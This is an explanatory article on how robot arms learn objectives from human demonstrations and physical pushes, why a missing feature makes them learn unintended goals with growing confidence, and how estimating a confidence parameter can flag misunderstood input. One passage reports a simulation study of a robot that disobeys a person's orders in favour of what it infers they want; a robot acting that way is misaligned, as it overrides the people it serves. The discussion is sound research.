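# Unintended Learning from Human Feedback in Robots and the Limits of Confidence Estimation

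## What does a robot infer when a person guides or pushes it?

Unintended learning is a change in a robot's objective that the person teaching it did not mean to cause. It arises in reward learning (also called inverse reinforcement learning), in which a robot observes what a person does and computes an objective that would explain it. Whether the person guides the robot through a whole task or pushes it while it works, the robot treats the action as evidence about what the person wants and adjusts its behaviour to match. The core studies of how this goes wrong date from 2018 to 2021. They build on a rule for learning from pushes that Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues presented in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017).

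A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a spot on a table where a person is sitting. On the way, it passes a laptop. The arm would get the cup there without help, but it carries the cup so high above the surface that the cup would break if it slipped, so the person presses the arm down.

Most robots designed to work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring anchored to its planned path. The arm yields when a person presses it and returns to the path when they let go, so they have to press again or hold it down all the way across. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that this wastes information, because people usually push a robot on purpose when it is doing something wrong. If the robot's path was the best one for its objective and a person still had to intervene, the objective was not quite right, and the push is evidence of what it should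 have been.

### Features, weights and the hypothesis space

To use the clue, the robot needs a way of writing down objectives. It starts from features, which are measurable aspects of its behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave their arm three of them for a scene much like this one. Each is a total over the path, which the robot stores as a string of positions, or waypoints:

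- efficiency, the sum of squared velocities, which is large for fast or roundabout motion;
- table, the sum of the distances between the cup and the table;
- laptop, a penalty for every waypoint inside a sphere of radius L around the laptop, equal to L minus the distance. With L at 30 cm, a waypoint 10 cm from the laptop adds 20 cm to the total and one at half a metre adds nothing.

If Φ stands for the list of totals and θ for a list of weights, one per feature, the robot's objective is the weighted sum

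C(path) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃.

This is a cost, and the robot plans the path that minimises it. Some papers write it as a reward to maximise, which flips the signs. With weights of [0, 1, 0], only closeness to the table counts, so the best path drops to the tabletop at once and stays there. With [0, 0, 1], only the laptop counts, so all paths that stay outside the sphere are equally good.

The hypothesis space is the set of all objectives that the robot can write in this form, and it can be small. Doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged, so only the proportions matter. For learning from full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues let each weight be 0, 0.5 or 1 and then scaled each weight vector to the same length, which left 19 distinct objectives. The robot could conclude only that a person wanted one of those 19, or spread probability over them.

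### Two kinds of evidence, one model of the person

In a demonstration, a person guides the robot through the whole task, from start to goal, while the robot only supports its own weight. A correction is a push on the robot while it carries out the task by itself. The push applies to only one moment of the path, so the robot has to infer the rest.

Neither is perfect. People are clumsy with seven-jointed arms, and a robot that took every wobble as deliberate would learn nonsense. The usual remedy is to model the person as noisily rational, meaning that good actions are likelier than bad ones but bad ones do happen. The formula comes from Boltzmann's statistical physics:

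P(input | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of input under θ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over every input the person could have given).

β sets how closely the robot expects the person to follow the objective. At β = 0, every input is equally probable, as if the person were acting at random. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the lowest-cost input, and in the limit the model describes someone who never errs. Suppose there are only two paths, a low one with cost 1 and a high one with cost 2. The model gives the low path a probability of 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5.

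To learn, the robot uses the model in reverse, inferring the objective from the person's input. Suppose it has two candidate objectives that it considers equally likely. Under the first, height matters and the two paths cost 1 and 2 as above; under the second, height is irrelevant and they cost the same. The person demonstrates the low path. By Bayes' rule, the first objective's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.59 if β is 1 and to 0.67 if β is 5, but doesn't change if β is 0. So β also determines how much the robot learns from a given input. Most methods fix β in advance, though later work estimates it from the input itself.

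The sum in the denominator is hard to compute because nobody can list every path a person might have taken. For demonstrations, which the robot doesn't have to process quickly, Bobu and colleagues approximate the sum with 1,500 sample paths, each the best path for a randomly drawn set of weights. They acknowledge that this sampling has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

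A correction leaves no such leisure, because the robot has to learn while the cup is still in the air.

### From a push to new weights

In principle, the optimal response treats the weights θ as a hidden quantity that the person knows and the robot does not. Each push is an observation of the weights, and the robot should act to do best on average given everything it has observed. Solving that problem exactly is far too slow for an arm with continuous motion. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the fuller journal account of the rule, explains the shortcuts. The robot keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible θ, plans as though that estimate were correct, and never acts merely to find out more. In the paper's simulations, the difference in performance between this approach and a more complete solution computed offline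 was negligible.

The procedure then goes as follows.

1. The arm follows the path that is cheapest under its current weights. The person pushes, and the robot measures the torque (turning force) at its joints.
2. The robot works out a path that the person might have preferred, by bending its own: deformed path = planned path + μA⁻¹U. Here U holds the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A ties each waypoint to its neighbours. Without those ties only the one pushed waypoint would jump to a new place. With them the neighbours move too, while the start and the goal stay put.
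3. It adds up the features along both paths and takes the difference, Φ_deformed − Φ_planned.
4. It changes the weights: θ' = θ − α(Φ_deformed − Φ_planned), where α is a step size.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that until the next push.

The fourth step follows from the Boltzmann model. With the denominator approximated around the planned path, the logarithm of the push's probability is −θ·(Φ_deformed − Φ_planned), plus terms without θ. The robot also assumes that the true weights are probably near its present estimate, which subtracts a penalty equal to the squared distance from that estimate divided by 2α. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the rule. If the push lowered a feature's total, the robot infers that the person wants less of that feature and raises its weight; it lowers the weight if the push raised the total. The rule has a plus sign in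 the 2017 paper because that version uses rewards. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the cost form given here.

β has dropped out of sight. Had the derivation carried it along, it would multiply the step, and since it never changes it can disappear into α. That is what makes this fixed-β learning: two pushes that bend the path in the same way move the weights by the same amount, whatever prompted them. The rule also covers demonstrations, with the demonstrated path standing where the deformed one stood.

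### The cup comes down

In an invented example of the rule, the path has seven waypoints, and the start and goal are both 40 cm above the table. The table weight starts at 0 and the efficiency weight stays at 1. Efficiency here is the sum of squared changes in height from one waypoint to the next. The robot plans a level path because it gains nothing by going lower. The person then presses the cup down by 10 cm at waypoint 2.

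| Height above the table (cm) | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 (push) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (goal) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 280 |
| Deformed path | 40 | 35 | 30 | 32.5 | 35 | 37.5 | 40 | 250 |
| New plan | 40 | 32.5 | 28 | 26.5 | 28 | 32.5 | 40 | 227.5 |

The table feature fell from 2.80 m to 2.50 m, a difference of −0.30 m. With α at 0.2, the new table weight is 0 − 0.2 × (−0.30) = 0.06. This positive weight penalizes height, so the path with the lowest total penalty now sags in the middle, as the last row shows.

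From waypoint 3 onwards, the new plan lies below both the deformed path and the old plan. The deformed path was only the robot's guess at what one push implied. The new plan comes from an objective that penalizes height everywhere, so the cup stays low for the rest of the trip, well past the place where the person touched the arm. If the cup is still too high, a second push of the same size raises the weight to 0.12 and lowers the middle of the path to 13 cm. The weight stops growing when the person stops pushing.

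The robot learns an objective, instead of just storing the altered path, so that it can apply a correction elsewhere. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person corrects the robot towards one table, and it then also moves closer to a second table further along. On the real arm, planning takes longer than the control loop allows, so the robot ignores further pushes until it has finished planning. The learning still converges. In one run shown in the 2020 study of demonstrations and corrections, where the feature was distance to the table, repeated downward pushes gradually raised the weight to about 1.0, its correct value.

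Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on ten people, all with technical backgrounds, using a seven-jointed JACO2 arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, in another it tilted the cup, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that only yielded when pushed and then returned to its path. Learning reduced the force people applied and the time they spent pushing, and it brought the path closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale for whether the robot had understood what they wanted, people gave the learning robot 5.1 on average and the other 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot any more predictable.

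These effects are large, but the set-up favoured the method. The experimenters chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand, and they gave the robot only two features, velocity and the one relevant to the task, so there was little doubt about what a push meant. With more features, a single push shifts several totals at once, and the rule changes the weight of every feature whose total shifted. Someone who lowers the cup may also tilt it a little, and the robot will then learn something about tilt. Losey and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that updates only the feature the person most probably meant to change. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) still raise the problem in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They observe that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters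 its posture, and that the person could have meant to teach any of these.

### Why so few features

Some robots are built to represent only two or three things about a task. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the need to update during the task from very little input, sometimes one push. A robot with only three weights to estimate can learn a lot from one push.

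The alternative is to drop hand-made features and let a neural network learn the objective from raw data such as joint and object positions. Because such a network can represent far more objectives, it learns far less from a single example. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person demonstrating how to keep a cup away from a laptop. From that one path, the network could just as easily conclude that the person wants the cup upright or prefers curved motion. Ruling out such interpretations takes many varied demonstrations, which are laborious to collect.

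The features a designer picks limit which objectives the robot can learn. Bobu and colleagues stress that this holds however the robot combines them; a neural network built on three features still has only those three to work with. A designer can't solve this by making the list complete, because nobody can name in advance everything that the robot's users might care about. In the coffee scene, the listed features cover efficiency, the table and the laptop. They don't include the distance between the cup and the person sitting there, and no choice of weights can add it.

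## Why can a sound learning rule teach the robot something the person did not mean?

The arm is carrying coffee to the table again, and this time the cup passes close to the person sitting there. She doesn't mind how high the cup travels, but she wants it further from her body, so she pushes the arm away. Bobu and colleagues introduced the problem with this scene in their 2018 paper. Distance from her body is a missing feature, an aspect of the task that she cares about but the robot does not represent. The robot's hypothesis space is therefore misspecified, because it contains nothing close to the objective she has in mind.

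### What the push does to the weights

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that height above the table is the only feature whose weight the robot can change. The weight starts at 0, and efficiency stays fixed at 1. Her push is mostly sideways, but people rarely move a seven-jointed arm in exactly one direction, and the arm dips a little. The height total of the deformed path comes out 0.4 lower than that of the planned path. With a step size α of 0.5, the update rule gives

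new weight = 0 − 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2.

The robot therefore plans a lower path. The calculation leaves out the sideways movement, which was the whole point of the push, because the robot keeps no total for it.

The lower path runs as close to her as the old one did, so she pushes again. If the height total falls by the same amount each time, the weight is 0.4 after two pushes and 1.0 after five. By then the robot moves just above the table but still passes close to her, so she still has a reason to push, and each further push adds to the error. If the arm had happened to rise a little each time, the same five pushes would have taught the robot to carry the cup high.

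Suppose the robot also has the missing feature, distance from her, and one push raises the total distance by 1.5. The weight on height still rises by 0.2, but the weight on distance becomes −0.75, so the robot now prefers to stay farther from her. It has still learned something false about height, but its next path swings away from her, and she probably doesn't need to push four more times. The stricter version of the rule, which updates only the feature the person most probably meant, could update distance and leave height alone, but when height is the only feature it can adjust, it has to update height.

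The arithmetic is right in both cases. The rule finds the most probable weights, assuming that some set of weights explains the push. Bobu and colleagues made this assumption explicit in 2020 by deriving the rule from a wider model, in which a push may also be about something the robot doesn't represent. The wider model reduces to the ordinary rule when the probability of such a push is set to zero.

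In the same paper, a person corrected a robot to keep a coffee mug upright, but the robot could reason only about distance to the table. The fixed-β robot learned table weights unrelated to what the person wanted, and its path oscillated. Bobu and colleagues don't trace each swing of the mug, but the learning rule suggests an explanation. Turning a robot's hand usually moves it up or down as well. A correction that happens to lower the hand raises the table weight and brings the next path down, while one that happens to lift the hand has the opposite effect.

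This is a single illustrative run, so it can't show how often such oscillation happens. But the side effects behind it are common enough. In recordings the same researchers made with twelve people, pushes about a feature the robot lacked still shifted the features it had.

### Would it help to stay uncertain?

The robot in these examples keeps one best guess at the weights, but a robot that hedges by keeping a probability for every objective can have the same problem. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts from a prior over objectives and updates it with each demonstration. Inverse reward design treats even the objective a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted. A method for physical corrections tracks how certain the robot is of each weight, then relies on the features it is sure of when planning and avoids the others. Bobu and colleagues object that all of these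 methods treat an input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without considering whether any hypothesis is.

Suppose a robot has two candidate objectives, "stay low" and "take the shortest path", and assigns them equal probability. The person actually wants the robot to keep its distance from her body, an objective it can't represent. Each input she gives has probability 0.30 under "stay low", 0.20 under "take the shortest path", and 0.90 under her real objective.

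| Inputs so far | Belief in "stay low" | Belief in "shortest path" | Probability of all inputs under "stay low" | Probability of all inputs under her real objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.0024 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.0000059 | 0.35 |

Every input multiplies the odds in favour of "stay low" by 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5, so ten inputs bring them to about 58 to 1. The robot is now 98% sure of an objective that explains her behaviour badly. Her real objective makes the ten inputs 59,049 times as probable as "stay low" does. If the robot had given that objective a prior probability of just one in a thousand, it would now be 99% sure of it. But her real objective is outside the robot's hypothesis space, so its prior is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it.

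Bayes' rule misses this because its last step divides each hypothesis's score by the sum of all the scores, so that the beliefs add up to one. If both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, 0.0003 and 0.0002, no belief in the table would change. The sum does carry information about how well the hypotheses fit in absolute terms, since it is tiny when all of them fit badly, but the division removes that information.

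Keeping a distribution over hypotheses helps because it stops the robot from committing fully to one of them after a single push. While two bad hypotheses fit about equally badly, the belief stays spread between them. But if one keeps fitting slightly better than the other, the belief eventually concentrates on it.

### More data, more certainty

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a learner's belief as data accumulate if none of its hypotheses is true. He showed that, under certain conditions, the belief concentrates on a set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true hypothesis if the model is correct, but it may contain several if the model is incorrect, and the learner need not settle on fixed probabilities for them.

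The members of this set are the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a connection that *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits to Berk himself. For a hypothesis that gives each possible input y the probability Q(y), when its real probability is P(y), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = the sum over all y of P(y) × log(P(y) ÷ Q(y)).

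The KL divergence measures how much the hypothesis underestimates the probability of the inputs that actually occur, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the predicted and actual distributions match and positive otherwise.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version of this result for much larger families of hypotheses and gave the intuition for it. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by the probability it assigns to all the data so far. With a lot of data, that probability is greatest near the hypotheses with the lowest divergence, so belief concentrates there. All the belief is divided among the hypotheses in the model, even if none of them is true.

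"Closest to the truth" sounds reassuring, as though the robot would at least end up with the best objective it can represent. But the divergence compares predictions of what the person does, and a hypothesis can predict her pushes fairly well while being wrong about what she wants. Suppose that when she pushes the arm away from her body it dips 70% of the time and rises 30% of the time. The robot has three hypotheses about height:

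| Hypothesis | Predicted share of dips | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | 80% | 0.028 |
| Height does not matter | 50% | 0.082 |
| Higher is better | 20% | 0.583 |

"Height does not matter" is correct, but the robot comes to favor "lower is better" because that hypothesis predicts a share of dips closer to the one observed. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and the pushes split exactly 70 to 30, the robot assigns "lower is better" a probability of 63% after ten pushes and 99.6% after a hundred. More data would cancel out wobbles that went up as often as down, but when the pushes consistently lean one way, the false evidence accumulates.

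Steinhardt and Evans made a similar point in a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A slightly flawed account of the real goal could easily do worse, and a learner trained only to predict accurately would then select the wrong explanation.

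They also ran a simulation in which certainty grew this way. Alice has nine days to finish some tedious work, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The learner observes each day whether she works, and infers how much finishing is worth to her compared with the effort. It models her as noisily rational, with an unknown amount of noise. A good planner who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, so the learner treats every idle day as evidence that she doesn't care. After six days it was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A learner whose model allowed for procrastination never became confident of the wrong answer.

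Alice's learner had a variable for what she wanted, but its model of how people act on what they want was wrong. This is a different kind of misspecification from a missing feature, but the evidence led to a wrong conclusion in the same way, because "doesn't care" fitted the idle days better than the other explanations available to the learner.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a robot arm. The standard result assumes independent inputs from one fixed distribution, but a person's pushes are not independent, because each one responds to a path that earlier pushes have shaped. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition is not enough even when the assumption holds. That condition is roughly that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis.

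For learners whose own actions change what they observe next, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves a weaker result. Belief concentrates on hypotheses that are nearly the best available given the mix of actions taken so far, and the best hypothesis can change as that mix changes. A robot that gets five pushes is nowhere near any of these limits, so the theorems are more useful for showing that continued correction alone won't fix a robot with the wrong features.

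### Why not just add the feature?

In the coffee scene, the robot should take its distance from people into account, so the right solution is plainly to give it a feature that measures that distance.

Other evidence also favors giving a robot more features rather than fewer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that receives orders from a fallible person and may either obey or do what it infers the person really wants, and compared its reward with that of a robot that always obeys. With irrelevant extra features, the inferring robot still earned more reward than the obedient one and eventually did as well as possible. With features missing, it could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. This difference makes sense because a robot can learn to give a useless feature a weight of zero, but it can't make up for a missing feature by adjusting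 the weights of the others.

Missing features also made the robot less obedient than it should have been, and a small example from the paper helps explain why. Three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the robot's two features. Whatever weights the robot gives those features, it never rates the middle action higher than both of the others. A person may have an excellent reason for ordering the middle action, but if that reason involves a third feature, the robot will never rate the action as the best choice.

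Milli and colleagues concluded that it is far better to err on the side of too many features than too few, but the conditions in their simulation favored that conclusion. Feature values were drawn independently at random, so no feature systematically varied with another, and the robot could learn which features were irrelevant from a long series of orders. Someone correcting a robot arm gives it only a handful of pushes, and each added feature is one more whose total a clumsy push can change.

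In 2018, Bobu and colleagues answered the objection by claiming that any model will, "by definition", ultimately fail to capture the motive behind some human actions. In 2020 they wrote that any model "could" fail, and only this weaker claim holds up. A hypothesis space can contain what a person wants, and it often does in a laboratory test where the experimenters choose the task. Outside the laboratory, nobody can be sure that the designer's list of features is complete. The 2020 paper treats such a list as the start of an infinite one, which a robot would need in full to express every possible objective, so any list a designer writes leaves something out. This does harm only if people act on a missing feature and their actions also affect a listed one. For a robot with one narrow job, a careful designer may include enough features that this seldom happens.

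Alternatively, the robot could enlarge its hypothesis space as inputs arrive. Bobu and colleagues warn that it could then overfit to the most recent inputs, for instance by inventing a feature that explains only the last five pushes. Neural networks that learn from raw data can represent far more from the start, but they need more examples.

The paper calls richer models desirable and describes its own work as complementary, but it argues that adding features can't be the only defence. A designer can foresee that people want hot coffee kept away from them, but is much less likely to foresee how a particular household wants the robot to treat its belongings. If someone steers the arm gently around a fragile vase and the robot has no feature for fragility, the ordinary learning rule will still turn that movement into weights on height, speed and any other features the robot has.

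## How can a robot notice that it does not understand the input?

When the person at the table pushes the cup away from her body, the robot's arm dips a little, and the ordinary learning rule infers that she wants the cup lower. But that would be an odd way to lower a cup, since a light downward press would have been enough. She pushed hard and almost sideways, so most of her effort did not change its height.

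In 2018, Bobu and colleagues used this kind of mismatch as a warning sign. People prefer not to waste effort, so a push that is a poor way of achieving one objective is often a good way of achieving another. If it is a poor way of achieving every objective the robot can represent, the person probably wants something the robot has no feature for, which would mean the robot's hypothesis space is wrong. A conference poster by Bobu and colleagues presents this as the key insight of the work.

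The robot needs to measure how well its objectives explain an input, and it can use β, a parameter already in the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the input instead of fixing it in advance, and since 2020 they have called this estimate situational confidence.

### Where the idea came from

Earlier work on robots that have to avoid colliding with people used β in the same way. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a small quadcopter flying across a room where a person is walking. The quadcopter predicts her movements by assuming that she is heading more or less directly for a known goal.

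Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient and treat it as a property of the person, high for someone who walks straight to the goal and low for someone who wanders. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model currently predicts the person's movements, so a low β means that the model is predicting poorly, whatever the reason. For example, the person might step around a coffee spill that is missing from the quadcopter's model. Her detour is sensible, but β is low because the model predicted a straight line.

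The quadcopter keeps a belief over about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates it after every step she takes:

new belief in β ∝ P(her step | her position, β) × old belief in β.

While she walks straight to the goal, the belief shifts towards high values of β and the predictions stay close to the direct route. If she turns off that route, the belief shifts towards low values and the predictions spread out. The planner rejects any path with an estimated collision risk above 1%, so the quadcopter gives her more room when the predictions are wider. The method also flattens the belief slightly between observations, so older steps count for less and confidence can recover. When the model includes several possible goals, the quadcopter keeps a joint belief over the goal and β. If a person walks to a goal that the model doesn't include, their movement fits none of the listed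 goals well and confidence falls.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared estimated β with two fixed values, 0.05 (almost no trust in the model) and 10 (a lot of trust). All three did about equally well when people walked to a known goal. When the unknown spill was in the way, the quadcopter that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When the goal was unknown, the distances were similar, but estimating β saved several seconds. The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, so the tests don't show how people's reactions would affect these results.

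*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach. It computes the same joint belief over β and goals on a graphics processor, which lets it make predictions 125 times a second and follow several people. According to the paper, earlier versions handled at most two people and forced the robot to move slowly.

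A quadcopter that loses confidence only has to keep its distance. The problem is harder for the arm with the coffee cup because it uses the person's input to decide what it should do, and chooses among mixtures of features instead of from a short list of places.

### One belief over objectives and confidence

For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to pairs. The robot assigns a probability b(θ, β) to every combination of weights and confidence, and after a demonstration x it computes

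b'(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

In an invented example, the robot can take only three paths. Path A is low and passes over the laptop, path B is high and goes round it, and path C is high and passes over it. The person demonstrates C because she wants to keep the cup away from her body. The robot has two objectives. Under "stay low", A costs 0 and the other two cost 1. Under "avoid the laptop", B costs 0 and the other two cost 1. β can be 0.1, 1 or 10, and all six pairs of objective and β start out equally likely.

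| Objective | β | Probability of path A | Probability of path C | Belief after seeing A | Belief after seeing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 14% | 30% |
| Stay low | 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 23% | 20% |
| Stay low | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 41% | 0% |
| Avoid the laptop | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 13% | 30% |
| Avoid the laptop | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9% | 20% |
| Avoid the laptop | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0% | 0% |

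Path A raises the belief in "stay low" from 50% to 78%, most of it at the higher values of β. Path C leaves the two objectives at 50% each and nearly rules out a β of 10. If the person demonstrates C five times, the robot puts 89% of its belief on the lowest β and still considers the two objectives equally likely.

Estimating β recovers some of the information lost when Bayes' rule divides by the sum of the scores. At β = 0, every path has the same probability under every objective, in this case one third. A very low β therefore works as a fallback hypothesis that none of the robot's objectives predicts the person any better than chance. An objective can become much more probable only if it predicts the person better than this fallback does. A robot with a fixed β has no such fallback, so the least bad objective can end up with most of the probability. At a low β, the objectives make nearly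 the same predictions, so a small advantage changes the odds between them only slightly, though it does change them because the lowest β on the robot's list is above zero.

The scheme works only if all the weight vectors have the same length. In the Boltzmann formula θ and β appear only as a product, so weights of [0, 2, 0] with a β of 5 predict the same behaviour as weights of [0, 1, 0] with a β of 10. If the length of θ could vary, the robot could report any confidence for the same predictions. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length at 1. The direction of θ then represents what the person wants, and β measures how well that explains what she did.

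The robot can't do the exact calculation, because it would have to sum over all possible paths for every possible objective. Instead, it uses a grid that pairs each of the 19 objectives with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, each about three times the one before. It starts by giving all 171 pairs equal probability. For each demonstration, it compares the demonstration's cost under each pair with the costs of the 1,500 sampled paths, multiplies the pair's probability by the result, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

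That is quick enough for three features when the answer isn't needed immediately. With ten features, the same three values for each weight (0, 0.5 and 1) would give 59,049 combinations, before removing weight vectors that differ only in length. Bobu and colleagues accept that the grid won't scale and suggest replacing it with established sampling methods.

Three single demonstrations show how the grid works. A computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible gave the correct weights and the highest β. A person's attempt at the same task also gave the correct weights, but with a lower β and a more spread-out belief. The third path was also computer-generated and flawless, but it was designed to keep the cup away from the person's body, and the robot had no feature for that. The belief spread almost evenly over all 19 objectives at the lowest values of β. The robot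 was therefore more confident when it saw an imperfect demonstration of an objective it could represent than when it saw a perfect demonstration of one it couldn't.

### Twelve people demonstrate with a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 12 people using a seven-joint JACO arm. After some practice, each person guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from the upper shelf of a cupboard past a laptop to a point just above the table. The researchers told them which aspect of the movement to focus on. The robot's features were always efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, so the instruction determined whether those features could explain the demonstration. The researchers computed the robot's belief afterwards, first from single demonstrations and then from all 12 together.

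In one task, people had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights, [0, 0, 1]. In the paper's detailed example, β peaked at 100, the highest value on the grid. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot was more certain of the weights, but β peaked at only about 1 because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop.

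That drop follows from using one β for everybody. In the invented example, ten demonstrations of path A make 10 the most probable β, but adding two demonstrations of path C brings it down to 1. A high β means that mistakes almost never happen, so even a couple of them make it improbable. The pooled β therefore measures how consistent the whole group was, and someone who sees only a moderate value can't tell that ten demonstrations were good and two were bad.

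In another task, people had to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot could not represent. Confidence was low for all 19 objectives, and combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more of the belief to the lowest values of β. The method differs most here from ordinary Bayesian learning with a misspecified hypothesis space, in which more data can make the robot more confident in a wrong objective. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) describes the low confidence as holding "regardless of the number of inputs".

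That description fits this task but not the whole study. In another task, a missing feature was correlated with a known one, and in a third, people found a known feature hard to demonstrate. Even the two clear cases have limits. For the body task, Bobu and colleagues show one person's result and the combined result, but not how many of the 12 people individually gave low confidence. They also measured only the robot's beliefs and never had it act on them.

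### How much of the push was wasted?

The robot receives corrections while it is moving, so evaluating a grid over weights and confidence would take too long. Bobu and colleagues (2018) found a way to estimate the confidence β without knowing the weights θ.

One model of a person pushing a robot's arm assigns two costs to the push. The first is the cost of the resulting path, θ·Φ, where Φ is the feature totals of the deformed path. The second is the person's effort, λ‖u‖², where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push u and λ sets how much effort matters. In this model, the person first chooses the feature totals she wants, then chooses a push that produces them.

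The second step is the useful one. Among all the pushes that produce the same totals, θ·Φ is the same, so it cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only effort is left:

P(u | Φ, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) ÷ (the integral of exp(−βλ‖v‖²) over every push v that gives the same totals).

Let u* be the smallest of those pushes. The integral has no simple solution, so Bobu and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function under the integral with a bell curve centred on u*. The curve's height is exp(−βλ‖u*‖²). It gets narrower as β grows, and the volume under it shrinks in proportion to β^(−k/2), where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Taking logarithms gives

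log P = −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant.

The first term gets worse as β rises, because a person who follows her objective closely shouldn't waste effort. The second term improves, because a model that expects precise pushes deserves more credit when it is right. The best β is where the two balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives −λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0, and therefore

β̂ = k ÷ (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

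The hat marks an estimate. The expression in the inner brackets is the effort the person wasted, assuming she cared only about the known features.

Suppose that k = 2 and λ = 1, and that the robot's only feature is height. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes with a squared effort of 1.00, and the smallest push with the same effect on height would have had a squared effort of 0.90. The estimate is 2 ÷ (2 × 0.10) = 10. The person who wants the cup away from her body also pushes with a squared effort of 1.00, but a squared effort of only 0.04 would have lowered the cup just as much. The estimate is 2 ÷ (2 × 0.96), or about 1. If the two dimensions are vertical and horizontal, the first push was about 18 degrees off vertical and the second about 78 degrees.

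Because the formula counts wasted effort in absolute terms, the estimate rises if she pushes in the same sideways direction but more gently. With a squared effort of 0.10, the smallest equivalent push falls to about 0.004 and the estimate reaches about 10. A gentle push in the wrong direction therefore produces as much confidence as a firm push in nearly the right one. This does limited damage, because a gentle push also changes the feature totals less, so the robot learns less from it.

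On the real arm, the robot finds u* separately for each feature, using a standard numerical solver that looks for the smallest push that changes the feature's total by the same amount. Bobu and colleagues chose this because people often change several features by accident when they mean to correct only one. It also keeps the test strict. If the alternative push had to match every total at once, there would be fewer pushes to choose from, so u* could only get larger and almost any push would look efficient.

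### What counts as a high score?

An estimate of 10 or 1 means little by itself because it depends on λ, which the designer chooses, and on how precisely people push robot arms. To interpret it, Bobu and colleagues needed pushes whose purpose they already knew.

The researchers recruited 12 more people to correct the same arm as it carried a cup. The arm followed a set path and did not learn from their corrections. Each person intervened once per run and was told to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its orientation. The researchers recorded the forces and joint angles, then computed β̂ afterwards with different subsets of the features. A push to straighten the cup counted as well explained if the robot had the orientation feature and as poorly explained if it didn't, so the same push could be an example of either case.

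Well-explained pushes had significantly higher β̂ than poorly explained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The β̂ values for poorly explained pushes clustered near zero, while those for well-explained pushes varied much more, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people managed the correction. The poorly explained pushes had considerable side effects on known features, and a fixed-β robot would have learned from all of them.

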